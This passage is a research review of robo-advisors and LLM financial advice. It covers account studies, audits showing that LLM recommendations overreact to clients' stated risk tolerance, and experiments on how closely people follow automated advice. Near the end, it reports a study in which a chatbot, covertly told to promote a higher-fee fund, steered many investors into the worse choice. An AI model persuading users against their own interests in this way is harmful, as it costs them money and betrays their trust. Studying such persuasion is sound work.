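Many human advisors, who might be expected to hold such clients back, have the same habits. Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, note that advised clients trade too much, diversify too little, favour their home market, chase returns and buy expensive funds, much as people who invest alone do. They cite a study by Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero (who also worked on the 2024 paper) that found biases in advisors' personal portfolios and trades, which the advisors probably passed on to their clients.

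Advisors who chase returns with their own savings presumably believe in doing so, and changing how they are paid won't change that belief. This limits what can be fixed by removing commissions, which are often blamed for bad recommendations. Clients also pay for advice, and Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, cite Canadian evidence that clients with advisors take more risk, but that the extra risk does not make up for the advisors' fees.

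Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, did find a benefit, though not in returns. They studied a large American service between 2014 and 2018 in which software managed the portfolios and human advisors looked after the clients. The service assigned new clients according to how busy each advisor was, so the match between client and advisor was close to random. To predict a client's behaviour, the researchers rated the advisor by how many of the advisor's other clients stayed with the service.

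Clients of advisors with high retention were less likely to quit, especially after poor returns. These advisors met their clients more often in normal times. Advisors with low retention became more active only after losses, when it was too late to make a difference. Clients' portfolios and realised returns did not differ significantly between the two kinds of advisor.

Greig and colleagues then used a model to infer how much clients valued the service from when they quit. They estimate that a client would need a lump sum worth 9.6% of their initial wealth to accept a low-retention advisor instead of a high-retention one. Most of that value comes from clients feeling better about the service, so it counts towards realised welfare rather than the realised outcome.

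The estimate assumes that clients stay because staying is good for them. A reassuring advisor and a persuasive salesperson could produce the same records, and the firm also benefits from retention, by about 0.26% of client assets in the model. The study compares advisors with one another, not with having no advisor. It is still good evidence that contact before a crash works better than contact during one.

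### What changes when a robo-advisor takes over

Rossi and Utkus studied Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service, which combines automated portfolios with access to human advisors and was then the world's largest robo-advisor. Loos and colleagues studied customers of a German online bank. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) examines French employee savings plans, and *Judge me on my losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) examines an investment platform during the 2020 crash.

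| Study | Robo-advisor's clients | Comparison | Returns | Risk | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and Utkus | 55,202 people who joined in 2015–2017 | The same people before joining | Expected return 3.0% a year, down from 3.2% | Volatility down 16% | Fewer trades by clients |
| Loos and colleagues | 11,145 people who joined in 2014–2017 | Existing customers before joining; other customers | Not an outcome measure | Share in risky assets up 9.5 points | More buying |
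| Bianchi and Brière | 14,191 employees, 2016–2021 | 18,848 people who started to sign up but declined | Up 2.6 points a year | Share in equities up 3 points | More rebalancing |
| Liu and colleagues | Users of the platform's robo-advisor | Similar investors who did not use it | Smaller losses in the crash, no difference in normal markets | Cut during the crash | Robo-advisor moved into safer funds |

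Vanguard's clients were mostly near or past retirement, with a median of about $408,000 in their accounts. Within six months of joining, the average share of their portfolios in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, and the share in international funds rose from 11% to 31%. Cash fell from 19% to 2%. Clients also made fewer trades, although people tend to trade more than usual just before joining, which exaggerates the drop. Rossi and Utkus estimate that the service saved each client about six hours a year.

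Rossi and Utkus judge performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. The average ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.38. They estimated how strongly each holding moves with world share prices and set its expected return accordingly, so a client's ratio could improve in a year when the account lost money.

The method also leaves out fees, a serious omission here. The funds' charges fell from 0.23% of assets a year to 0.10%, but the service costs 0.30% for anyone with less than $5 million, so most clients paid more in total than before. In a rough calculation from the group averages, expected return per unit of volatility rises by about 12% before fees but only 4% or 5% after them. This calculation doesn't include the time saved or any value from the financial planning.

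An earlier version of the study, Rossi and Utkus's *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), does use realised returns. It compares each client's realised Sharpe ratio with the American market's. Over six months, the difference rose from -0.014 before clients joined to 0.115 afterwards, mainly because they took less risk rather than because they earned more.

At the German bank, by contrast, clients took more risk. Their average share in risky assets, 44.6% before they joined, rose by about a fifth. They also diversified better, held more index funds and paid lower investment fees. Clients' starting portfolios probably explain much of the difference between the two countries. In the earlier Vanguard study, clients who had held no shares ended up with about 30% in them, while those who had held only shares reduced that allocation by about 30 percentage points. A robo-advisor moves people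 towards a moderate level of risk, so its average effect depends on how much risk its clients were taking before they joined.

Holding more shares should bring higher returns over the long run, but it also means larger losses in a crash. The German records end in October 2017, before clients had to decide whether to keep their shares through a severe crash.

### When the client keeps the final say

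The French service is more like a chatbot than the others are, because it cannot trade without the client's approval. It asks about the client's finances and attitude to risk, then proposes a portfolio from the funds in the employer's plan. If the client accepts, it makes the change. After that, it emails the client whenever the portfolio drifts too far from the target, and the client has to log in and approve the trades that would bring it back.

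Clients paid more attention to their accounts after joining, logging in about 0.3 times more a month, from an average of one. They also rebalanced more, but only when the service prompted them. About 44% of alerts led to some rebalancing, and when clients rebalanced, they followed the recommendation about 85% of the time.

The 2.6-point rise in annual returns, after fees, is very large compared with an average return of 3%. The extra 3 points in equities can explain only a little of it. To isolate the effect of rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared clients with people who had declined the service but whose portfolios were already close to its recommendation. The clients' returns were still about 1.2 points higher, so rebalancing seems to account for almost half the total rise.

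Some of this gain is probably due to the period studied. Rebalancing meant buying shares after they fell, and between 2018 and 2021 share prices recovered quickly. Bianchi and Brière's own estimate of the gain in expected returns is also about 2.6 points, but it lets expected returns vary over time. When they hold expected returns constant, the gain shrinks to between 0.5 and 1 point a year, which is probably a better guide to future clients' gains.

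They also calculated that automatic rebalancing would have earned clients 12.85% in total from September 2017 to June 2021. Clients actually earned 12.61%, while people who declined the service but held similar portfolios earned 7.03%. Letting clients decide therefore cost them only 0.24 percentage points on average over the whole period. Results varied widely, though. About one client in twenty lost 2.9 points or more a year by not following the alerts exactly, while others gained by ignoring them. The typical portfolio also had only 22% in equities, so a client with most of their savings in shares would have more to lose from a bad decision.

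Clients rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts in the downturns of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi calls this concerning because disciplined rebalancing matters most in a downturn. Ignoring an email is a much smaller mistake than selling everything, but the drop suggests that an advisor without control of the account loses influence when the client most needs advice.

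Keeping control can also hurt investors more than it did in France. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied people who used a robo-advisor to make loans on a Chinese peer-to-peer platform. Those who kept adjusting how much they relied on it, in response to its latest results, tended to do worse.

### Robo-advisors in the 2020 crash

Liu and colleagues matched people who used a platform's robo-advisor with non-users who had similar characteristics and portfolios before the crash. The users lost significantly less, and the advantage came from the money the robo-advisor managed, not from what they managed themselves. The Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* puts the advantage at nearly 13% a day. This can't mean percentage points, because a daily gap that large would add up to more than the whole crash within a few days.

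The robo-advisor did better over the downturn because it moved into safer funds as prices fell, while the human investors mostly left their portfolios alone. Standard advice is to hold, as those investors did, and the robo-advisor's move was closer to the selling that advisors warn against. To keep its advantage, it would have had to move back into riskier funds early enough in the recovery, as the panic sellers of 2008 also needed to do. This result doesn't show that robo-advisors in general protect clients in a crash, because a rebalancing service such as Vanguard's does the opposite and buys shares.

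Clients can also react to falling prices by leaving the robo-advisor. *Good old lockdown*, by Boulu-Reshef and Jones, uses records from the leading French robo-advisor. In March 2020, its clients made 141 withdrawals, about twice as many as in February, totaling €2.5 million. But clients also deposited about €11 million that month and made far more unscheduled deposits than in February.

Clients appear to have stayed calm, but the study has no comparison group. It also counts a new client's first payment as a deposit, so some of the money came from people who had never been through a market fall with the service. Nervous clients could also have switched to the safest portfolio without withdrawing anything, which the withdrawal figures would not show.

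### Who gained most

Most of the studies find larger gains among people whose investing had more room to improve. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) found that a robo-advisor helped poorly diversified investors hold more stocks, with less volatility and better returns. Investors who were already well diversified ended up holding fewer stocks. In Germany, the changes were generally larger for people who had invested alone than for those who had used a human advisor. *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022), an earlier version of the French study, found larger gains in returns for people with small portfolios and lower pay. The Star Tribune reported that younger and less experienced investors gained most in the 2020 crash.

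The Vanguard evidence is less consistent. The clients who gained most had held few shares in the 2024 version but many in the 2020 version. The samples differ somewhat, but the more likely reason is that the 2024 version measures expected performance and the 2020 version measures realised performance. An advisor using the two versions to identify the clients it can help most would get opposite answers.

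### People who choose advice

In all of these studies, it is hard to separate the advisor's effect from changes the client would have made anyway. Suppose a woman inherits some money at 50 and decides to take her finances seriously. She signs up with a robo-advisor and stops picking stocks, but she would have stopped without it. If we compared her account before and after she signed up, we would credit the robo-advisor with the whole improvement.

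Before-and-after comparisons control for anything about a person that stays the same, such as education or long-standing caution, but not for a change in attitude when they join. Rossi and Utkus point out that Vanguard's software chose the new portfolios by a formula that clients did not know, so such a change can hardly explain what the portfolios contained. This argument is convincing about the holdings, but less so about what clients would have earned without the service. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal, and their main tables leave out anyone who quit within six months.

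The bank's marketing department contacted customers about the robo-advisor at random times, which helped Loos and colleagues test the change-of-heart explanation. Customers who joined within 30 days of a message were less likely to be reacting to an event in their own lives. The effects on them were at least as strong as on others who joined, which counts against that explanation, although customers still chose whether to respond.

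Liu and colleagues' matching controls for differences that appear in the data, such as the contents of a portfolio. Investors who look identical in the data can still differ considerably in temperament, the trait one would most like to hold constant in a study of a crash.

The French researchers compared clients with people who had completed the questionnaire and seen the recommendation but declined it. Both groups were interested in advice, although one had some reason to decline. The results were similar when the researchers instead compared clients with people who had ignored the offer or whose employers did not offer the service. Their best evidence comes from the alerts. They worked out when people who had declined would have received one, and found that the two groups behaved alike until the alert date. Afterwards, clients moved closer to their target portfolios than the others did,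 which a change in attitude months earlier cannot easily explain.

Greig and colleagues studied clients who were assigned a human advisor by workload, so the clients hadn't chosen their advisor, but they had all chosen to use the service. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, studied a change in who could join. When a large American robo-advisor cut the minimum it required to open an account, more middle-class investors joined, but not more poor ones. The researchers estimate that the new clients' welfare rose moderately, and by three times as much for the middle-aged as for millennials. These estimates come from an economic model of what the investors could have achieved alone, not from tracking what later happened to them.

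Only a randomised trial completely removes the bias that arises because clients choose whether to take advice. Even a perfect correction for that bias would not show how advice affects people who don't want it, and they are usually the majority. Of the 646,884 French employees with access to the robo-advisor by November 2018, 14,635 had signed up, or about 2%.

### No account studies of LLM advisors yet

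No published study appears to follow the accounts of people who took advice from an LLM. The closest study, *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), examines what happened to financial analysts' work after the data provider FactSet added generative AI to its product. Its estimates cover analysts who had access to the product, because the data do not show who used the AI tool.

The same obstacle is worse for households. A brokerage can see that a customer sold in a crash, but not that the customer had asked ChatGPT about it the night before. The new account connections could change this, since they let OpenAI see users' balances as well as their conversations. Robinhood's trading agents would be even easier to study, because each has its own account. But comparing those accounts with other customers' would still be biased by self-selection, since someone who hands money to a trading agent is unlikely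 to be a typical investor.

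## Tests of the recommendations AI systems give

Because researchers lack account records, they mostly judge LLM advisors by their advice. They give a model exam questions or a description of a client, then check what it recommends. Several teams repeated such tests thousands of times in 2026. They found that a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, but its advice depends heavily on how clients rate their own willingness to take risks.

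### Exam questions

Certified Financial Planner (CFP) is a widely recognised credential for American financial planners. Its exam has an answer key, which makes it a convenient benchmark. Origin, which sells an AI financial advisor, reports that its product averaged 96.4% across eight CFP exam modules, against 79.5% for human planners. Origin's *AI vs Human Financial Advisors* calls the test "CFP-style", so it was not the official exam.

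A score like this measures whether the system knows tax rules, estate law and standard planning methods, and can apply them when the question supplies the relevant facts. Clients often leave facts out. Someone who asks whether to put $20,000 into a fund may not mention a credit card debt at 24% interest, and the advisor has to think to ask about it. One of the eight modules covers the psychology of financial planning, and Origin reports a lead of 7.7 points over GPT-5 on it. A high score on that module suggests that the system can identify the recommended response to a frightened client, but it isn't evidence that the client would listen.

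### Invented clients and human experts

Researchers can get closer to real advice by describing a client to an AI system, asking for a recommendation and comparing it with an expert's. The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) describes one such study, in which Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie compared ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard with professional bankers on ten client cases. The method's weakness is that it assumes the experts are right.

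In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked 190 private-banking advisors in Western Europe to read about ten fictional wealthy clients and choose one of seven portfolios for each, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). They then gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same task. The human advisors' choices averaged 3.68. When the prompt included no information about a human advisor, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 steps lower and Gemini's was 1.15 steps lower.

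Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimate that moving one step down the scale lowers expected return by about one percentage point a year and long-run volatility by only about 0.35 points. By this estimate, ChatGPT's cautious advice would have cost about 0.2 points of expected return a year, and Gemini's about 1.2.

The published version of the study covers nine LLMs, and its results are more mixed. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the models still chose safer portfolios than the humans did, but some newer ones chose riskier portfolios, and GPT-5.2 closely matched the human choices in one version of the test. The most cautious AI set-up would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, 18% less than the £230,700 from the average human recommendation. The annual returns would be roughly 3.2% for the AI set-up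 and 4.3% for the human recommendation.

Those figures leave out the human advisor's fee. A typical fee of 1% a year reduces the human result to about £190,300, only slightly more than the client would have with the most cautious AI. If the fee is above 1.03%, the client would do better with even that AI.

The human average is also a doubtful guide to the right level of risk. Advisors who held more shares themselves reported more shares in their real clients' portfolios and were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. The advisors answered in late 2019 and early 2020, after a long rise in share prices, which may have made them bolder.

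The 20-year projections also assume that the client never sells. If a client following the average human recommendation made one panic sale as costly as the 22% loss in the opening example, they would finish with about £180,000, less than under the most cautious AI advice. But only 9% of the American households in the brokerage study panic-sold at least once in thirteen years, and if the safer portfolio is only slightly less volatile, it may not prevent many of those sales. Extra caution could suit the clients most likely to panic, but making it the default would be expensive for everyone else.

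### How much depends on stated risk tolerance

Another approach can test advice without knowing the correct portfolio. Suitable advice has to reflect both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for loss, which depends on factors such as income, savings and how soon they need the money. A 30-year-old with a secure job and a 70-year-old with debts may both call themselves aggressive investors, but the 70-year-old has much less time to recover from a crash. An advisor that gives both clients the same portfolio has probably overlooked the difference in their capacity for loss.

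Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, used this idea to test GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4. They invented 1,000 clients and varied ten characteristics, including age, income, savings, debt and risk tolerance, almost independently of one another. Each model divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo then trained simpler statistical models to predict the allocations from these characteristics, and measured how much each prediction depended on each characteristic.

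The table gives the share of predictive weight that fell on the client's stated risk tolerance. In the web-search condition, the model had to look up current interest rates and market news before answering.

| Model | Shares | Shares, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
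| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", in which a decision that should draw on many facts comes to depend on one or two. Age and investment horizon mattered somewhat, and income hardly mattered. The newer models relied on a wider range of facts. For example, GPT-5.4's allocation to cash depended more on the client's liquid assets than on risk tolerance.

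The problem would be hard to notice from a few answers. GPT-4o relied most heavily on a single fact, yet its portfolios varied most between clients, so they would have looked the most personal. The written explanations can also mislead. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the German research institute SAFE, compares leading models' advice on the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, each in its own language. The explanations mentioned local conditions, but the advice was nearly uniform across countries. The advice also ignored the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it.

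In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 LLMs on 64 investor profiles. According to Ross and Lo's summary, they also found that the models put a lot of weight on risk tolerance, but considered this broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. In the simplest version of that theory, attitude to risk is the only personal fact that affects how much someone should hold in shares. But that version ignores wages, debts and retirement dates, which determine how large a loss a client can afford.

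Human advisors seem to react less to this one answer. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked professionals and lay people how much fictional investors should hold in risky assets. Both groups broadly followed portfolio theory, and the professionals generally responded more than lay people to the investors' characteristics. Both groups' advice also reflected their own characteristics and portfolios.

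Rumpf and colleagues later compared an LLM's advice with advice from lay people and professionals. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LLM's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as either group's. This sensitivity is a fault if the client's declared tolerance is unreliable. Otherwise it may not be, because human advisors often recommend similar portfolios to clients who differ a good deal.

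### The same prompt and the same person

The simplest test of consistency is to send a model the same prompt several times. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the profiles of 1,000 invented investors, giving each model every profile five times. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. Gemini gave the same recommendation all five times for 91.5% of the investors, GPT for 89.2% and Claude for 83.0%. No model switched between the safest and the riskiest portfolio for the same investor. This is good consistency, although small variations would rarely show up with only three portfolios to choose from.

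The models agreed with one another less often, with all three recommending the same portfolio for 72.9% of investors. GPT and Gemini matched on 94.2%, so most of the disagreement came from Claude, which chose the safest portfolio for 28% of investors while the others chose it for about half. Claude also recommended more risk to people saving for education than to people saving for retirement, and the other two did the opposite. A client's choice of chatbot can therefore affect the recommendation as much as some of the facts the client provides.

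The models' reasoning looks somewhat better in this study than in Ross and Lo. Risk tolerance and time horizon had very large effects on the recommendations, and income, age and the client's goal had smaller ones. The two studies used different models and different menus of investments, so the improvement may not be entirely due to newer models.

Researchers can also use profile tests to detect bias by changing only one personal detail. The Bond researchers estimated how likely each model was to recommend the riskiest portfolio to a well-paid 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, a profile they picked because small effects would be easy to see. For Gemini, the probability was 37% if the man was white and between 27% and 29% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian, though the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak. They found no effect of ethnicity for GPT or Claude. In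 their tests, only Claude's recommendations clearly differed between men and women, but Choukhmane and colleagues found a gender difference in GPT-5.2's advice.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still give unstable advice, because the way people describe themselves can change. Bakshi and colleagues used a large American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. In 2009, 41% of households gave a different answer than they had in 2007.

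The researchers built profiles of 800 of these real households and asked seven models what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in shares. Each model saw every profile twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with everything else unchanged. The recommended percentage moved by an average of 10.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3 points for Mistral Large 4, with the other five models (Grok 4.7, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) in between. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by an average of 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

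Some of this movement is reasonable, since people's attitudes do change. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as the client's true attitude plus random error. The correlation between the two years' answers, ρ, was 0.47. The facts in the profile explained a share R² = 0.21 of the differences in people's answers. The best estimate of someone's attitude starts from the answer their facts would predict and moves towards the answer they gave by a fraction

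λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

For example, if a client's age, wealth and so on predict an answer of 2 on the four-level scale and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33. A one-level change in the answer should therefore change the advice by about a third as much as it would if the answer were perfectly reliable.

The models did not discount the answer nearly that much. When the researchers told them that answers to this question were very reliable, five of the seven responded to the answer about as strongly as they did without that information, and the two Claude models responded only somewhat more strongly. On this basis, the advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

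That multiple is less certain than the movement. It assumes that the "very reliable" prompt brings out each model's real view of how attitude should affect a portfolio. It also counts every change of answer between the two interviews as error, although a financial crisis happened between them. Bakshi and colleagues have not seen a reliability as high as 0.8 for any single question. If we use that figure instead of 0.47, six models still overreact by 30% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 roughly matches the benchmark.

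Younger clients got the least stable advice. The recommendation moved by 20 points on average for people under 40 and by 10 for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and their changes also moved the models' recommendations more.

### Warning the model, or asking the client

Bakshi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that answers to the risk question are unreliable. This made the advice steadier for most models but also moved it towards a standard middle portfolio. For people who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% in shares to 22%. That could be an improvement for someone who ticked the wrong box, but it goes against the stated wishes of someone who meant their answer.

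Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's new answer differed by one level from an earlier one, and the advisor asked about the difference. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points, compared with 33.5 when the advisor didn't ask. If the client confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly more than it would have without the question. Real clients will be less clear than these scripted ones, and the researchers supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that a chatbot would ask it unprompted.

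These results suggest how an LLM advisor could encourage panic selling. Ross and Lo note that investors tend to understate their risk tolerance after recent losses. Suppose a client with 60% of their savings in shares asks a chatbot for a new allocation during a crash and describes themselves as one level more cautious than before. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, a change of one level moved the recommended allocation to shares by about 20 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. The chatbot would then recommend selling between a third and a half of the client's shares at a low price.

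A clarifying question might not help here, because a frightened client would probably confirm that they want less risk. The advisor would have to tell whether the client's attitude had changed permanently or only until prices recovered. No one has tested this directly. The average answer in the survey barely changed between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that many people's stated attitudes don't change in a crash, or at least recover soon afterwards.

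### Scoring by profit or by what customers buy

Some AI systems recommend particular shares, bonds and funds. Developers usually score these systems in one of two ways. A profit-based score is the return a customer would have earned by buying the recommended assets and holding them for a fixed period. A transaction-based score measures how well the recommendations predict what the customer went on to buy. If customers invest well, a system that predicts their purchases should also make them money.

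*Investors Are (Not) Always Right* (Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far the scores can differ. A system recommends five assets, and the customer later buys the first four. The transaction-based score gives an asset in position j a value of 1/log₂(j + 1) if the customer buys it, so the top of the list counts most. The values for the four purchases add up to 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.56, out of a possible 2.95 for all five, which gives a score of 0.87 out of 1. But all four assets lost value, and the five together returned −5.6%.

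Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues prove that the two kinds of score are independent across all possible customers and lists. For example, suppose there are only two assets, A, which will rise, and B, which will fall, and the system recommends one of them. The four possible customers buy neither asset, only A, only B, or both. Recommending A matches the purchases of two of the four customers, and so does recommending B. The profit depends only on which asset is recommended, so knowing the profit doesn't help predict how many customers the recommendation will match.

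Real customers are not a complete set of every possible customer, so the proof only shows that a good transaction-based score doesn't guarantee a profit. What happens in practice depends on how well people choose. To find out, Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues used records of 29,090 customers of a large European financial institution, covering the Greek market from 2018 to 2022. They tested 12 recommendation systems on 61 dates and scored each customer's top ten assets over the following six months. These are some of the results:

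| Source of recommendations | Match with purchases (0 to 1) | Average monthly return | Volatility relative to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, which predicts returns from past prices | 0.02 | 2.6% | 2.1 times |
| LightGCN, which learns from customers' purchases | 0.34 | 0.04% | 1.7 times |
| The assets customers buy most | 0.27 | 0.06% | 1.5 times |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.9 times |
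| Market average | n/a | 0.8% | 1 |

The system that best predicted purchases earned almost nothing, less than a random list would have. Across roughly 1.5 million combinations of customer, system and date, the correlation between the scores for predicting purchases and for earnings was −0.13, which is weak but in the opposite direction from what developers would hope for.

The main reason seems to be the customers' own choices, since their investments earned about 0.2% a month, well below the market. On about 85% of the dates, the correlation was positive if customers were beating the market and negative if they were not. The researchers also invented customers with unrealistic skill, who always bought from among the 50 assets about to rise most. For these customers the correlation became positive, but it was only 0.13.

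The profit-based score also has serious problems. It doesn't account for risk, so a system would score well for putting a cautious retiree into speculative shares that happened to rise. The random forest's picks were about twice as volatile as the market. The score leaves out dividends as well. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues tested periods of up to a year, but about 80% of the customers held their investments for more than a year on average. They recommend reporting profit alongside any transaction-based score, which would be an improvement, since only two of the 35 earlier papers they surveyed had reported both.

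Users' satisfaction can also be a poor measure of the quality of LLM advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied with an extroverted LLM advisor even though it gave worse advice.

The customers in the Greek data never saw the scored recommendations, so nobody knows whether they would have followed the advice. The audits of LLMs also cover only the advice itself, so they can reveal errors, inconsistency and bias in a recommendation, but not whether a client acts on it or sticks with it. Suppose two advisors both recommend 60% in shares, but one also warns the client that the portfolio could fall by a quarter and agrees with them what to do if it does. Tests that score only the allocation would rate both advisors the same, even though the client who was warned is probably more likely to keep the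 shares in a crash.

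## Experiments with people who receive automated advice

Assigning advice at random avoids the self-selection that weakens account studies. In the trials so far, people moved partway towards automated advice, whether it was good or bad, and they did best when software carried out good advice for them. Their satisfaction with an advisor was a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. Most trials took an hour or less and involved small sums, and none appears to have followed people's own savings through a falling market.

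### Optional advice and automatic investing

The longest trial ran for ten weeks in 2022. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, recruited 1,000 people in Britain, of whom 742 took part in the investment stage. Each started with £50 of experimental money and could divide it among a few invented assets every week. At the end, 100 people drawn at random received the value of their portfolios.

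The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group invested alone, and another saw a recommended portfolio each week but had to make the trades themselves. In the third group, software applied the recommended portfolio each week unless the participant overrode it. Promising people a robo-advisor did not make them more likely to join.

The safe asset lost 10% a week, an exaggerated version of inflation's effect on cash. Two risky assets each multiplied the money by 2.8 in one of three equally likely outcomes and by 0.1 in the other two. They paid off in different outcomes, so anyone who held equal amounts of both reduced their risk without lowering their expected return. A fourth asset became available in week seven, but a mix of the other three beat it in every outcome.

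The recommendations depended on each person's attitude to risk, which the researchers inferred from a choice among five small lotteries. They used the same attitude to score people's decisions. For each portfolio, they calculated a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the person should find as attractive as the portfolio. The amount by which this fell short of the best available portfolio's certainty equivalent is the cost of the person's mistakes in pounds.

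| | No advice | Optional advice | Automatic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of mistakes | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced the two risky assets correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Share of money in the trap asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| People holding only the safe asset in week ten | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

In about 10% of weeks, participants with automatic advice overrode it and moved to a portfolio that was worse for them by the researchers' measure. Following every recommendation would have cost them nothing by definition, so overrides account for the whole £2.55 cost, or about 5% of the starting money. One participant emailed to say that the trap asset was clearly the best choice and that they would keep overruling the bot "unless it changes its tune".

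People in this group who visited the site departed further from the advice after weeks in which every risky asset had lost money. This is the closest result to panic selling in any of these trials, but the measure doesn't show whether people moved into safer or riskier assets.

Part of the difference between the groups comes from inattention. People without automatic advice started with everything in the safe asset, and anyone who never traded stayed there. By the last week, only 36% of those investing alone and 42% of those with optional advice visited the site. The benefit of automation is still real, since actual clients are inattentive too, but not all of the 39% in the safe asset had moved there out of fear.

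The figures in pounds also depend heavily on the lottery question, a single choice with at most about £2 at stake. Someone who gambles with £2 might sensibly refuse to gamble with £50, and the scoring would count that refusal as a mistake. By this measure, holding only the safe asset for ten weeks cost the most cautious participants roughly 50p and those classed as indifferent to risk nearly £33. The results on the trap asset are more reliable, because it was a bad choice whatever a person's attitude to risk.

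A good score did not mean a good financial result. The recommended portfolio for someone indifferent to risk held none of the safe asset. Its expected final value was the full £50, but that average depended on a few very large wins, and someone who followed the advice perfectly had nearly a three-in-four chance of finishing with less than £1. The average portfolio in the trial ended at £19.22, little more than the £17.43 that the safe asset alone would have left. Lambrecht and colleagues had good reason to score decisions ex ante, since ten weeks of results would mostly reflect luck, but their trial can't show that advice left people with more money.

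### How closely people follow AI advice

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two portfolios generated by GPT-4 models, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their own. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (a little over $20), depending on how their final portfolio did in a simulation.

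About 81% of participants made changes, and nearly all of those moved about halfway towards the advice. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably change their Sharpe ratios. Although 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, this was true for only 3%.

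Following advice only partly limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. If clients followed only 37% of each swing, the 20-to-28-point swings in recommended shares that Bakshi and colleagues found would move clients' actual holdings by 7 to 10 points. A frightened client who already wants to sell might follow advice to sell more closely, but nobody has tested this.

Chatbots can also persuade people to make a plainly worse choice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two invented index funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For the amount each person had decided to invest, one fund always left them with more money. Without the investors' knowledge, the researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one fund, chosen at random. Other investors talked to a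 human advisor who earned a commission for steering them to one fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Person without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial advisor | 82% | 38% |

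Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew the bank might profit from their choice, but this did not make them detectably more sceptical. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors spoke to one.

Being good at the task gave limited protection against bad advice. Among people who invested larger amounts, 88% chose correctly on their own, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Herweg therefore argues in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that regulators should require providers to align their advice with customers' interests.

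### Satisfaction and decision quality

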